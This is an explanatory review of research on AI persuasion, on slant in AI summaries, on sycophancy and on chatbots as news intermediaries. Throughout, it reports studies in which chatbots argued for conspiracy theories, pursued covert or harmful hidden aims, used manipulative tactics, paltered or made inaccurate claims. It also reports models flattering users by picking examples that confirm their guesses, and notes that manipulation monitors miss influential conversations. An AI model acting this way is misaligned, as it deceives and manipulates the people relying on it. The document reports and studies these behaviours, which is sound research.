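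Researchers also disagree about whether conversation itself makes AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 52% more persuasive for the larger GPT-4.5. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that interactive chats did no better than a single generic message, and both had effects of 2.5 to 4 points. Differences in sample size may explain part of the disagreement. A nine-minute conversation can also include many more facts than a 200-word message, so some of the advantage Hackenburg and colleagues found could come from length.

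Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. At 0.30 points per claim, 15 extra claims would add 4.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues randomized the instructions but not the number of claims, so something else about a factual style could explain part of this link. Lin and colleagues tested the effect of facts more directly by forbidding the chatbot to use facts and evidence. Its persuasive effect fell by more than half, according to *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025).

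If people are persuaded mostly by facts, a persuasive model works largely by choosing which facts to mention. A model arguing for high-speed rail can draw on everything it has learned about railways, give 25 points in its favour and leave out the cost overruns. The listener is then like the reader who saw three favourable reports out of ten. The first favourable report in that example raised a trusting reader's belief by 17 points, while a typical claim in these conversations moved opinion by less than a third of a point. People evidently discount most of what a chatbot tells them, but it can keep making claims.

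### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of the claims the AIs made, and it rated 81% as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But the most persuasive settings were also the least accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

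The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes runs out of well-supported ones and adds doubtful ones. In that case, an owner who wants to steer people gains little by telling the model to lie, at least on questions where plenty of true facts support each side.

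Lin and colleagues also found that, across countries and models, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although all had instructions to stick to the facts.

An owner does not need the largest model to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. A cheaper method added more, raising a small open model's effect from about six points to nine, roughly equal to that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The small model wrote at least 12 versions of each reply, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to persuade.

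### Conspiracy theories

Most conspiracy theories have little true evidence in their favour. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes people harder to mislead. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. A fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false. The researchers did not include a control group without a persuasive chat because earlier studies had found almost no change in belief among people who talked to an AI about something else.

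The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

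In the first two experiments, the model raised people's belief in their theory about as much as it lowered it. In the first experiment, though, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference. When told to argue for the theory, the standard model did so in 97% of conversations.

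People also rated the misleading version's arguments as stronger and more informative, and in the first experiment it raised their trust in AI more. As with Williams and Carroll's chatbots, a company looking at these good ratings would miss the problem. People who already trusted AI changed their views more in both directions, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. A warning about a model's political bias also makes the model less persuasive, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

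Telling the model to use accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds, for two reasons. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it once it started listing accurate facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14 points on average. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but raised belief only 64% as much as the standard model did.

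That remaining effect is an example of paltering. The model stressed suggestive facts, left out their context, or put two true claims side by side so that they implied a false one. The accuracy instruction reduced persuasion more than one might expect from the finding that false claims add nothing to political persuasion. This is probably because a model arguing about railways can replace a false claim with a true one, but a model arguing that the moon landing was staged has few true claims to use.

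Corrections worked well. After the conversation, the researchers told the people who had heard the case for a theory that the AI had misled them, and a second chat rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about six points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment was initially 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. This rose to 99% after the first chat and fell to 10% after the correction. Because the correction came immediately, the researchers could not measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it. Rebutting false claims would also be less effective against a chatbot that had used only true ones.

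The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, compared four leading models of the time and allowed them to invent evidence. Belief in the theories rose by 23 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 21 with Grok 4 and 16 with Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by 14 points with GPT-5.2, because that model usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. A developer can therefore build a capable model that mostly resists such instructions, but the results for the other three models show that this doesn't happen by default.

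Participants in this experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the chat, and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by no more than nine points with any model after they heard the case for it. People may be more cautious about what they repeat in public than about what they believe, which would slow the spread of false beliefs.

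### What conversation adds to one-sided text

Hackenburg and colleagues compared most of their participants with people whom nobody had tried to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used a more demanding comparison, in which the control group read cards with arguments chosen to favour one side. Everyone in that study received slanted information, so the difference between the groups shows how much a conversation adds to slanted text.

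The 10,101 participants lived in the UK, the US and India. Each did one of three tasks: considering a question of public policy, dividing a sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or choosing between two fictional food supplements. Two-thirds of them talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model had a covert goal in all of these conversations. It had instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information in half of them, and instructions to use manipulative tactics in the other half.

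Among people who began on the opposite side, the researchers counted how many changed sides. Among those who began neutral or in agreement, they counted how many moved at least halfway from their first answer to full agreement.

| Task and outcome | Read one-sided cards | AI with a covert goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: became much firmer | 47% | 55% | 56% |
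| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: became much firmer | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: became much firmer | 58% | 50% | 59% |

Conversation added the most in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking to the model may have helped people engage with technical details that the cards alone did not make clear. If so, part of the effect came from better understanding, although the model used that understanding to promote one of the two funds.

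In the health task, conversation was sometimes less persuasive than the cards. Among people who started neutral or already preferred the promoted supplement, 50% became much firmer after talking to the model with only a covert goal, compared with 58% after reading the cards, a statistically significant difference. The share who changed sides was also lower after conversation, but not significantly. The health cards were written as reviews by other users, which may have made them unusually convincing. The model's built-in caution about health may also have made its conversations dull, and people in this task rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable than people in the other two tasks did.

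Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and blaming an out-group, but only in the policy conversations. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. As in the experiment by Giannouris and colleagues, an aim was enough to change how the model presented things. In conversations with simulated users, the rate was 22.3% with a covert goal but 1.9% when the model's task was to help the user decide. The exact rates are less certain because another language model did the counting. It agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57% of difficult ones.

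A model told to use manipulative tactics did so in more than three times as many replies as one that wasn't, but the two did not differ significantly in their effect on policy views. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt changed fewer minds, while those in which it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the user changed more. These are correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because the user is already resisting.

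Results from one country did not carry over well to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more likely to act on health and policy questions, for instance by signing a petition, even though fewer of them became firmer in their views. The researchers measured these effects in a single session and then told participants about the deception, so the study gives no evidence about lasting effects.

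### Hidden aims in everyday advice

Covert goals may matter most in ordinary requests for advice, where the user doesn't expect an argument. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. The model had a harmful hidden aim, a benign one or none, and sometimes it also had a profile of the user. A model with the harmful aim of increasing dependence might offer a lonely user its own company. Participants rated a related statement, such as that AI can provide emotional support, before and after five to ten exchanges.

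These ratings moved by about 16 points on average, though the median change was close to zero. The average isn't comparable to the 9.4 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, because it counts movement in either direction and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden aim. Answers shifted a good deal during the conversations, but the average doesn't measure how far a hidden aim pushed them.

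For their main result, Shen and colleagues applied four published methods for spotting manipulation or judging persuasion to all the conversations and compared the scores with how far each person's rating had moved. Eight of the nine scores had no significant relationship with that change. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. Language models asked to predict a person's new rating did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but their predictions were off by 14 to 17 points on average.

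This fits Akbulut and colleagues' finding that using manipulative tactics more often does not mean more influence. If well-chosen facts do much of the persuading, a monitor that looks for appeals to guilt and false urgency will miss many of the conversations that influence people most. Shen and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues, in which an AI given only a hidden incentive moved people towards harmful financial and emotional choices nearly as effectively as one given explicit psychological tactics.

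### Would it work outside an experiment?

Most of these participants came from websites that pay people to take part in research. They had agreed to read what a chatbot wrote and had little else to do, whereas a voter at home can close the window. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their results, because the most persuasive conversations are the longest and contain the most factual claims, and people may not choose to have them. Participants stayed for seven turns on average when they could have left after two for the same fee, but they had already signed up for a study.

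A persuasive chatbot's effect on a whole electorate depends on how many voters use it. Suppose a campaign's chatbot moves each user by 9.4 points and 5% of voters try it. The average shift among all voters is then 0.47 points. If 40% of the effect lasts a month, the shift falls to 0.19 points. Voters also hear from the other side, as Vargiu and Nai point out, and a rival's chatbot could cancel much of what remains.

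Changes in behaviour were also smaller than changes in stated opinion. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy task, talking to the AI that had a covert goal raised the share of participants who changed sides from 31% to 46%. The share willing to donate part of their bonus to a matching cause rose only from 12.1% to 14.6%, which was not statistically significant. In the finance task, however, the share who staked extra money on their chosen investments rose from 52% to 60%, which was significant.

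Some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. This probably does not explain the whole effect, since more than a third of it remained a month later in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. The experiments could also underestimate the effect. Nature Asia notes that participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made them more guarded than someone asking an assistant for advice.

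Getting people's attention is a much bigger problem for a campaign's chatbot than for an assistant that people already bring their own questions to. If half of all voters discussed an issue with one assistant and it moved each of them by 9.4 points, the average shift across all voters would be 4.7 points, with no rival chatbot in the conversation. That is an upper estimate, since an assistant that argued as hard as these models did would annoy many users and attract notice. A weaker slant would be harder to spot, and the assistant could repeat it in many conversations. These experiments tested only one or a few conversations per person, so they cannot show whether small shifts would add up over months or wear off.

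## AI summaries that shift opinion without being told to

The chatbots in those experiments were instructed to argue one side or pursue a hidden goal. People who ask an AI about a strike, a food supplement or a long report usually get an answer from a model with no such instruction. The answer can still favour one side, because a summary has to leave out most of its source and reword the rest. A default slant is a bias in a system's ordinary output that no one asked for in the prompt.

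### What a summary loses

A language model writes a summary one word or part of a word at a time. It chooses each piece from those likely to come next, given the source, the user's request and the patterns it learned in training. This process does not guarantee that the facts in the summary are a fair sample of those in the source.

Summaries easily lose qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than the research supported. In Technology Networks' *Your Favorite AI Chatbot Might Be Exaggerating Scientific Findings*, Peters gives the example of a finding that 75% of Dutch students with obsessive-compulsive disorder also struggle with attention deficits. A summary that says students with the disorder struggle with attention deficits omits both the percentage and the country. Similarly,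 changing "was effective" to "is effective" presents the result of one trial as a general fact about a drug.

The worst models overgeneralised in up to 73% of cases when summarising research. Inside Higher Ed's *AI Research Summaries “Exaggerate Findings,” Study Warns* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's summaries were nine times as likely as the original abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion, and those of Llama 3.3, a Meta model, were 39 times as likely. Summaries by older models such as GPT-4 were about 2.6 times as likely. Anthropic's Claude models were the most faithful, so the problem is avoidable. But telling models to stay faithful to the source and avoid inaccuracies made generalised conclusions about twice as likely.

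These errors tend to make research sound more conclusive than it is. One summary turned a finding that a diabetes drug did better than a placebo into an endorsement of the drug as safe and effective. Someone who read many such summaries could overestimate how well drugs work and how many people they help.

A summary can also distort proportions. If 90 people in an online discussion oppose a new road and 10 support it, a summary that gives each side one sentence makes opinion look evenly divided. *First Impressions* (2026) describes an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries made people mistake polarised discussions for balanced ones. The paper also cites evidence that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links below it, where they might have found what the summary left out.

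Readers may also learn less. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. People who learned about a topic from chatbot summaries were faster than those who used web search, but they remembered fewer concrete facts. Their advice afterwards also varied less from person to person.

### Where a default slant comes from

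Training data can give a model a slant that appears even when the user's question doesn't mention the subject. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on misleading posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. When the models were asked about the fires, the claim that there had been arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Ten of the twelve questions did not mention arson, and 13 of the 15 answers containing the claim were responses to those questions. The models could also repeat the story without the false number of arrests, so a fact-checker who searched only for the number would miss some of these answers. The effect ranged from 2 to 8 answers out of 12 across three separate training runs.

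Training data can have this effect even if nobody has planted anything in it. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024) argues that models favour majority accounts of history because they learn to predict text partly from how often it occurs. Safeguards against offensive output can also slant a model's answers, for example by stopping it from discussing historical violence.

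Human feedback may also lead chatbots to exaggerate findings. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Peters suggests that the people who rate answers during training may prefer those that sound helpful and widely applicable. A model trained on their ratings could then learn to leave out qualifications. This explanation is plausible, but his comparison of summaries did not test it.

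### Search pages, history and product reviews

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested how much a slanted summary matters when it appears among ordinary search results. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four disputed health topics. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed benefits, others had one that stressed harms, and a control group saw no summary. The summary appeared at the top or in the middle of the page.

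Attitudes moved towards the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, whether it stressed harms or benefits. This is roughly the distance from the middle of the control group to its 60th percentile. Summaries that stressed harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Those that stressed benefits had no significant effect on either, although the difference between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance.

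Placing the summary at the top had a further effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support. Summaries that stressed benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic, much as Epstein's search rankings did, and on people who trusted AI. Because the researchers chose each summary's position, the experiment shows how a slant can affect readers, but not how slanted real search summaries are.

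Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, measured the effect of a model's own slant. Their 1,912 American participants read about the Seattle general strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Each person read summaries from Wikipedia or GPT-4o. The model wrote a default version, in the role of a historian and teacher, and versions with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

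Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 |

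The default effect was small, equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step along the scale. It was still about half as large as the effect of asking for a liberal framing and about as large as the effect of asking for a conservative one.

The result is also somewhat fragile, because Shu and colleagues found no significant default effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect within each group. The comparison also uses Wikipedia as the standard, which could have its own slant. GPT-4o tended to frame many similar events in a liberal way, even without the role of historian, but newer models may lean differently.

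An AI's tone also affects how much it changes people's beliefs. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also moved people towards the AI's position, but were less likely to make them change sides.

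The largest effect comes from a much smaller study of product reviews, with only 70 participants. After reading an AI summary of a review, 84% were willing to buy the product, compared with 52% after reading the original. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes this as customers being 32% more likely to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 62% more likely. The researchers attribute the effect to the positive framing the model introduced. One proposed reason, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, is that models give extra weight to the start of a text. If so, a review that opens by praising a camera and ends by reporting a broken battery would produce a summary more favourable than the review itself.

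The study had so few participants that the exact size of the gap is uncertain. If 35 people had read each version and answered once, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 53 points. Participants also said what they would buy but didn't spend any money. A short text may also appeal more than a rambling one, whatever its slant.

### Memories of an accident

Summaries can also change what people remember seeing. For *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno, of Georgetown University and the University of Washington, made two 25-second animated videos. In both, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up. The junction has a stop sign in one video and a yield (give way) sign in the other (Centrum.cz, *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*).

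The researchers had ChatGPT and Gemini summarise each video five times. The National reports that the 20 summaries omitted, on average, 51.6% of the details the researchers considered central, and that 19 did not mention the collision. Some said there was no pedestrian, according to TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge*. This suggests that the models failed to recognise what happened in the video, rather than merely judging the collision unimportant. The omission rate therefore gives little indication of how much models leave out when they summarise text.

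In a separate test, people watched a video and read a 21-sentence ChatGPT summary of it one or two days later. Half read an accurate summary, and the other half read one in which the researchers had changed the road sign, according to Clubic's *L’IA vous fait croire à des événements qui n’ont jamais existé*. Everyone then named the sign they remembered from the video. The researchers analysed answers from 328 people. Of those who read the accurate summary, 83.6% named the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading one, according to Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories*.

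Telling people that the misleading version came from an AI did not significantly improve their accuracy. Of those told this, 46.3% were right, compared with 43.4% of those told that it came from a human professional.

The gap of almost 39 points overstates how much damage the false detail did, because the accurate summary probably reminded some people of a sign they had forgotten. For instance, if 65% would have been right without reading anything, the misleading summary lowered accuracy by about 20 points and the accurate one raised it by about 19. The test also used a planted error, so it does not show whether a summary that leaves out the collision would make people forget it. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that misleading information can alter memories, whoever provides it.

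### Evidence that fits the user's guess

A default slant can also depend on who is asking because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that sycophancy can mislead even people who reason perfectly, if the model chooses examples that fit what they already believe.

Suppose a learner is trying to discover which three-number sequences a hidden rule allows. There are two possible rules, which the learner considers equally likely. The narrow rule allows 10 sequences, and the broad rule, which is the true one, allows 100, including those 10.

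If a chatbot picks examples at random from the 100 allowed sequences, there is a 90% chance that the first one breaks the narrow rule and so rules it out. But suppose the learner mentions the narrow rule as a guess, and the chatbot picks an example that fits it. If the learner believes the example is random, they will reason that it had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one. The odds on the narrow rule rise from 1:1 to 10:1, or 91%. After a second such example they are 100:1, or 99%, so the learner is almost certain of a false rule even though every example was genuine.

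A learner who guesses the broad rule gets examples that fit that rule instead. The first example disproves the narrow rule nine times out of ten, and these learners' average belief in the narrow rule falls to 9%. If half of all learners make each guess, the average across all of them is still (91% + 9%)/2, or 50%. Most of them have become more confident, but as a group they are no closer to the truth. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any set of possible rules, as long as people guess each rule in proportion to how likely they think it is.

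To test the theory, 557 people played a game based on one that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. An AI running on GPT-5.1 showed each person the numbers 2-4-6. The person guessed the rule behind them, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and then did the same for two more sequences. The true rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Many people first guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two.

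| How the AI chose the next sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The model that wasn't told how to choose sequences had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often, probably because random examples challenged their first idea and showed them a wide range of what the rule allowed. A fifth version of the AI was told to praise people enthusiastically but not how to choose sequences, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. The choice of examples therefore seems to have done more harm than the flattery did.

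This was a game of about five minutes, and people with strong political or medical beliefs might react differently. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose sequences fitted their guesses. It is unclear why the model behaved as it did. It may have learned from human ratings that agreement pleases people, or it may have treated each guess as a request for a matching example.

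Users can create a similar problem by how they phrase a search. Batista and Griffiths cite research by Leung and Urminsky, who found that people often search for something like "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects". An accurate summary of the risks would answer that search but could leave the user with a one-sided view of caffeine.

### When a summary reduces bias

A summary can also be less slanted than its source. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 13,777 articles from 15 American news outlets, five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning. They had the AI features of the browsers Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet summarise every article, producing 41,331 summaries. Language models and a text classifier then rated the articles and summaries.

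In the average summary, the source article fully supported 82.8% of sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the article did not confirm, often because the model had added background. Edge's summaries had the highest share of supported sentences (88.3%) and Chrome's had the lowest (76.6%). Accuracy hardly varied with an outlet's politics. However, this measure covers only what a summary includes, so a summary could score 100% and still mislead by omission.

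The summaries were also calmer and more neutral than the articles. About 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones got a less biased summary, while 94.7% of neutral articles got a neutral one. The summaries toned down anger in 56.1% of angry articles and introduced it in only 2.3% of the others. They did less well with fear, toning it down in 21.2% of fearful articles but increasing it in 11.7% of the others.

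The browsers treated the two parties differently. They moderated 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans but only 22.6% of articles hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were almost equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. The researchers suggest that the difference may simply be because news articles express support for and hostility towards the two parties differently.

Whatever the cause, this can make the remaining partisan coverage more lopsided. The sample contained 4,203 articles hostile to Republicans and 835 favourable to them, a ratio of about 5 to 1. At the average rates, about 3,253 hostile and 491 favourable summaries would remain, a ratio of 6.6 to 1. But the surplus of hostile items would shrink from 3,368 to about 2,762, so someone who read only the summaries would see less partisan news overall.

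This study is good evidence against the idea that AI summaries generally make news more partisan. It is compatible with the experiment by Shu and colleagues, because a model has less freedom when it rewrites one article than when it writes a history from everything it has learned. However, Xia and colleagues rated texts and did not measure readers' opinions. Less anger is also not always an improvement, since a calm summary of an article about a preventable disaster might leave readers less concerned than the facts justify.

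In two experiments on simulated social media, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) found that AI summaries raised the quality of users' comments without systematically making them more toxic (*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*).

### Whether small effects add up

A shift of 0.1 on a five-point scale would matter much more if it grew with every summary a person read. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release on the study by Shu and colleagues, describes the effects as modest but suggests they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) gives this some support, since people in its experiments became more biased after repeated interactions with a biased AI. But those experiments did not track political opinions over months of ordinary use.

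How much the effects add up depends largely on how quickly they fade. Suppose a month of summaries moves a reader's opinion by s, and a share r of any existing shift survives to the next month. If the slant never changes, the total shift approaches

total = s / (1 − r)

If s is 0.1 and 40% of the shift survives each month, about the same share as in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, the total never exceeds 0.17. If 90% survived, the total would approach 1.0, a full step on the scale. The formula also assumes that every month adds as much as the first, but readers may learn little from the tenth summary with the same slant.

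To test whether the effects accumulate, researchers could give people AI assistants that are equally accurate but have different default slants, and survey their opinions every month for six months. The gap between the groups should keep widening if the effects accumulate, and level off after a month or two if they fade quickly or people stop responding to the slant. Surveying them again several months after they stopped using the assistants would show how much of the shift lasted.

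Such an experiment would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one between GPT-4o's default summaries and Wikipedia, and about 3,200 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a gap half that size. It would also need a group that used no AI assistant, because comparing the assistants with one another would not reveal a slant they all shared.

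## AI assistants as a source of news, 2023 to 2026

A small slant in AI answers matters more when more people read them. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Six in ten said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure. About half used chatbots. Four in ten used them to look for information, but only 13% used them to get news. In a Pew survey from August 2025, 9% said they got news from chatbots often or sometimes, and 16% said they rarely did. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't show whether more people are getting news from chatbots.

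The use of AI chatbots for news is growing worldwide, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The share of people who use a chatbot for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and it was 17% in the youngest age group. Only 1% called AI their main source. Among those who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions and 34% ask for summaries. A third ask whether a news source is reliable, so the chatbot can influence how much they trust other sources.

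Many people who get news from chatbots don't regularly check the original source. In the 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4%, a little under half of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the source. People tend to overstate such habits. CounterPunch describes a small study in which many people who worried about political bias in the news regarded chatbots as neutral.

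### From a question to an answer

In early 2023 most chatbots answered from their training data alone, so they could not report the previous day's events. The main ones now search the web before answering. A model turns the user's question into search terms, a search system returns pages, and the model picks among them, writes an answer and adds links.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately chatbots answer questions about the news in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they used a language model to write 150 multiple-choice questions, each with five options, from that day's BBC reports in six languages. They put the questions to six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The models answered 88.1% of the questions correctly, and the best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% correctly. When the researchers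 switched off web search, accuracy fell to between 51% and 61%.

A false detail in a user's question can slant the answer. If someone asks why the mayor resigned, when she only threatened to, the model may look for reasons for the resignation. Suzgun and colleagues put false details like this into some of their questions. Models that had scored 88% to 96% on the normal questions scored 19% to 70% on the altered ones. One model accepted the false detail 64% of the time, the highest rate among the models.

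AI assistants are also limited by which pages their search systems are allowed to read. The BBC tells AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) not to collect its pages, and has threatened legal action against firms that ignore this. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the two OpenAI models cited it in almost none, even though every question came from a BBC report. Suzgun and colleagues think this difference reflects compliance with the BBC's rules at least as much as search skill. A publisher that blocks crawlers protects its income but leaves more room in the answers for sites whose owners want them crawled.

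Most mistakes came from what the search returned. In 71.5% of the errors, the model had found either nothing relevant or a page on the right subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant seamen, but models used English pages that gave the figure as 10–12%. Accuracy on Hindi questions was 79%, against 89–91% for the other five languages, and models cited English Wikipedia more often than any other source for Hindi questions. No one intended to give Hindi speakers a foreign account of their own news, but a default slant of this kind affects far more people than most deliberate ones.

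When the model writes the answer, it also follows its system prompt, the instructions that the company places before every conversation and that users normally don't see. Products from different companies can therefore treat the same article differently. Xia and colleagues found that Microsoft Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles but 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally.

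Readers may take the links in an AI assistant's answer as proof. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. A few of those claims were invented, and the rest had no citation. A model that cites sources more often is not necessarily more accurate. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, GPT-5 gave a source in 97.8% of its answers and ranked fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro gave one least often and ranked third.

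### Why the error rates differ so much

The best-known audit, run by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, looks much worse for the assistants. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, seriously wrong or missing sourcing in 31%, and major accuracy problems in 20% (EBU, 2025). The BBC and EBU also reported improvements since an earlier BBC study.

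These journalists judged whole answers, including their context and their separation of fact from opinion, whereas Suzgun and colleagues scored one fact at a time. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. About 40% of such answers would therefore contain a mistake. Multiple choice also makes questions easier to answer. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. However, the broadcasters judged answers about news they produce, and they have a commercial interest in proper credit for it.

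Audits of election answers disagree even more. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources in a study by the company Forum AI. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, found clear factual errors in about one answer in twenty.

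| Audit | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| EBU, 2025 | Any significant problem | 45% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Wrong choice out of five | 12% |
| Forum AI in Bloomberg Government, May 2026 | Fault in accuracy, bias or sources (elections) | 90% |
| Same | At least one factual error (elections) | Nearly 36% |
| Innovating for the Public Good in NPR, October 2026 | Clear factual error (elections) | 5.1% |
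| Same | Clear error or misleading claim (elections) | 10.9% |

Models improved between these dates, but much of the spread in failure rates is clearly due to differences in how failure was defined. Readers need to know what the judges counted as a failure to interpret a headline rate.

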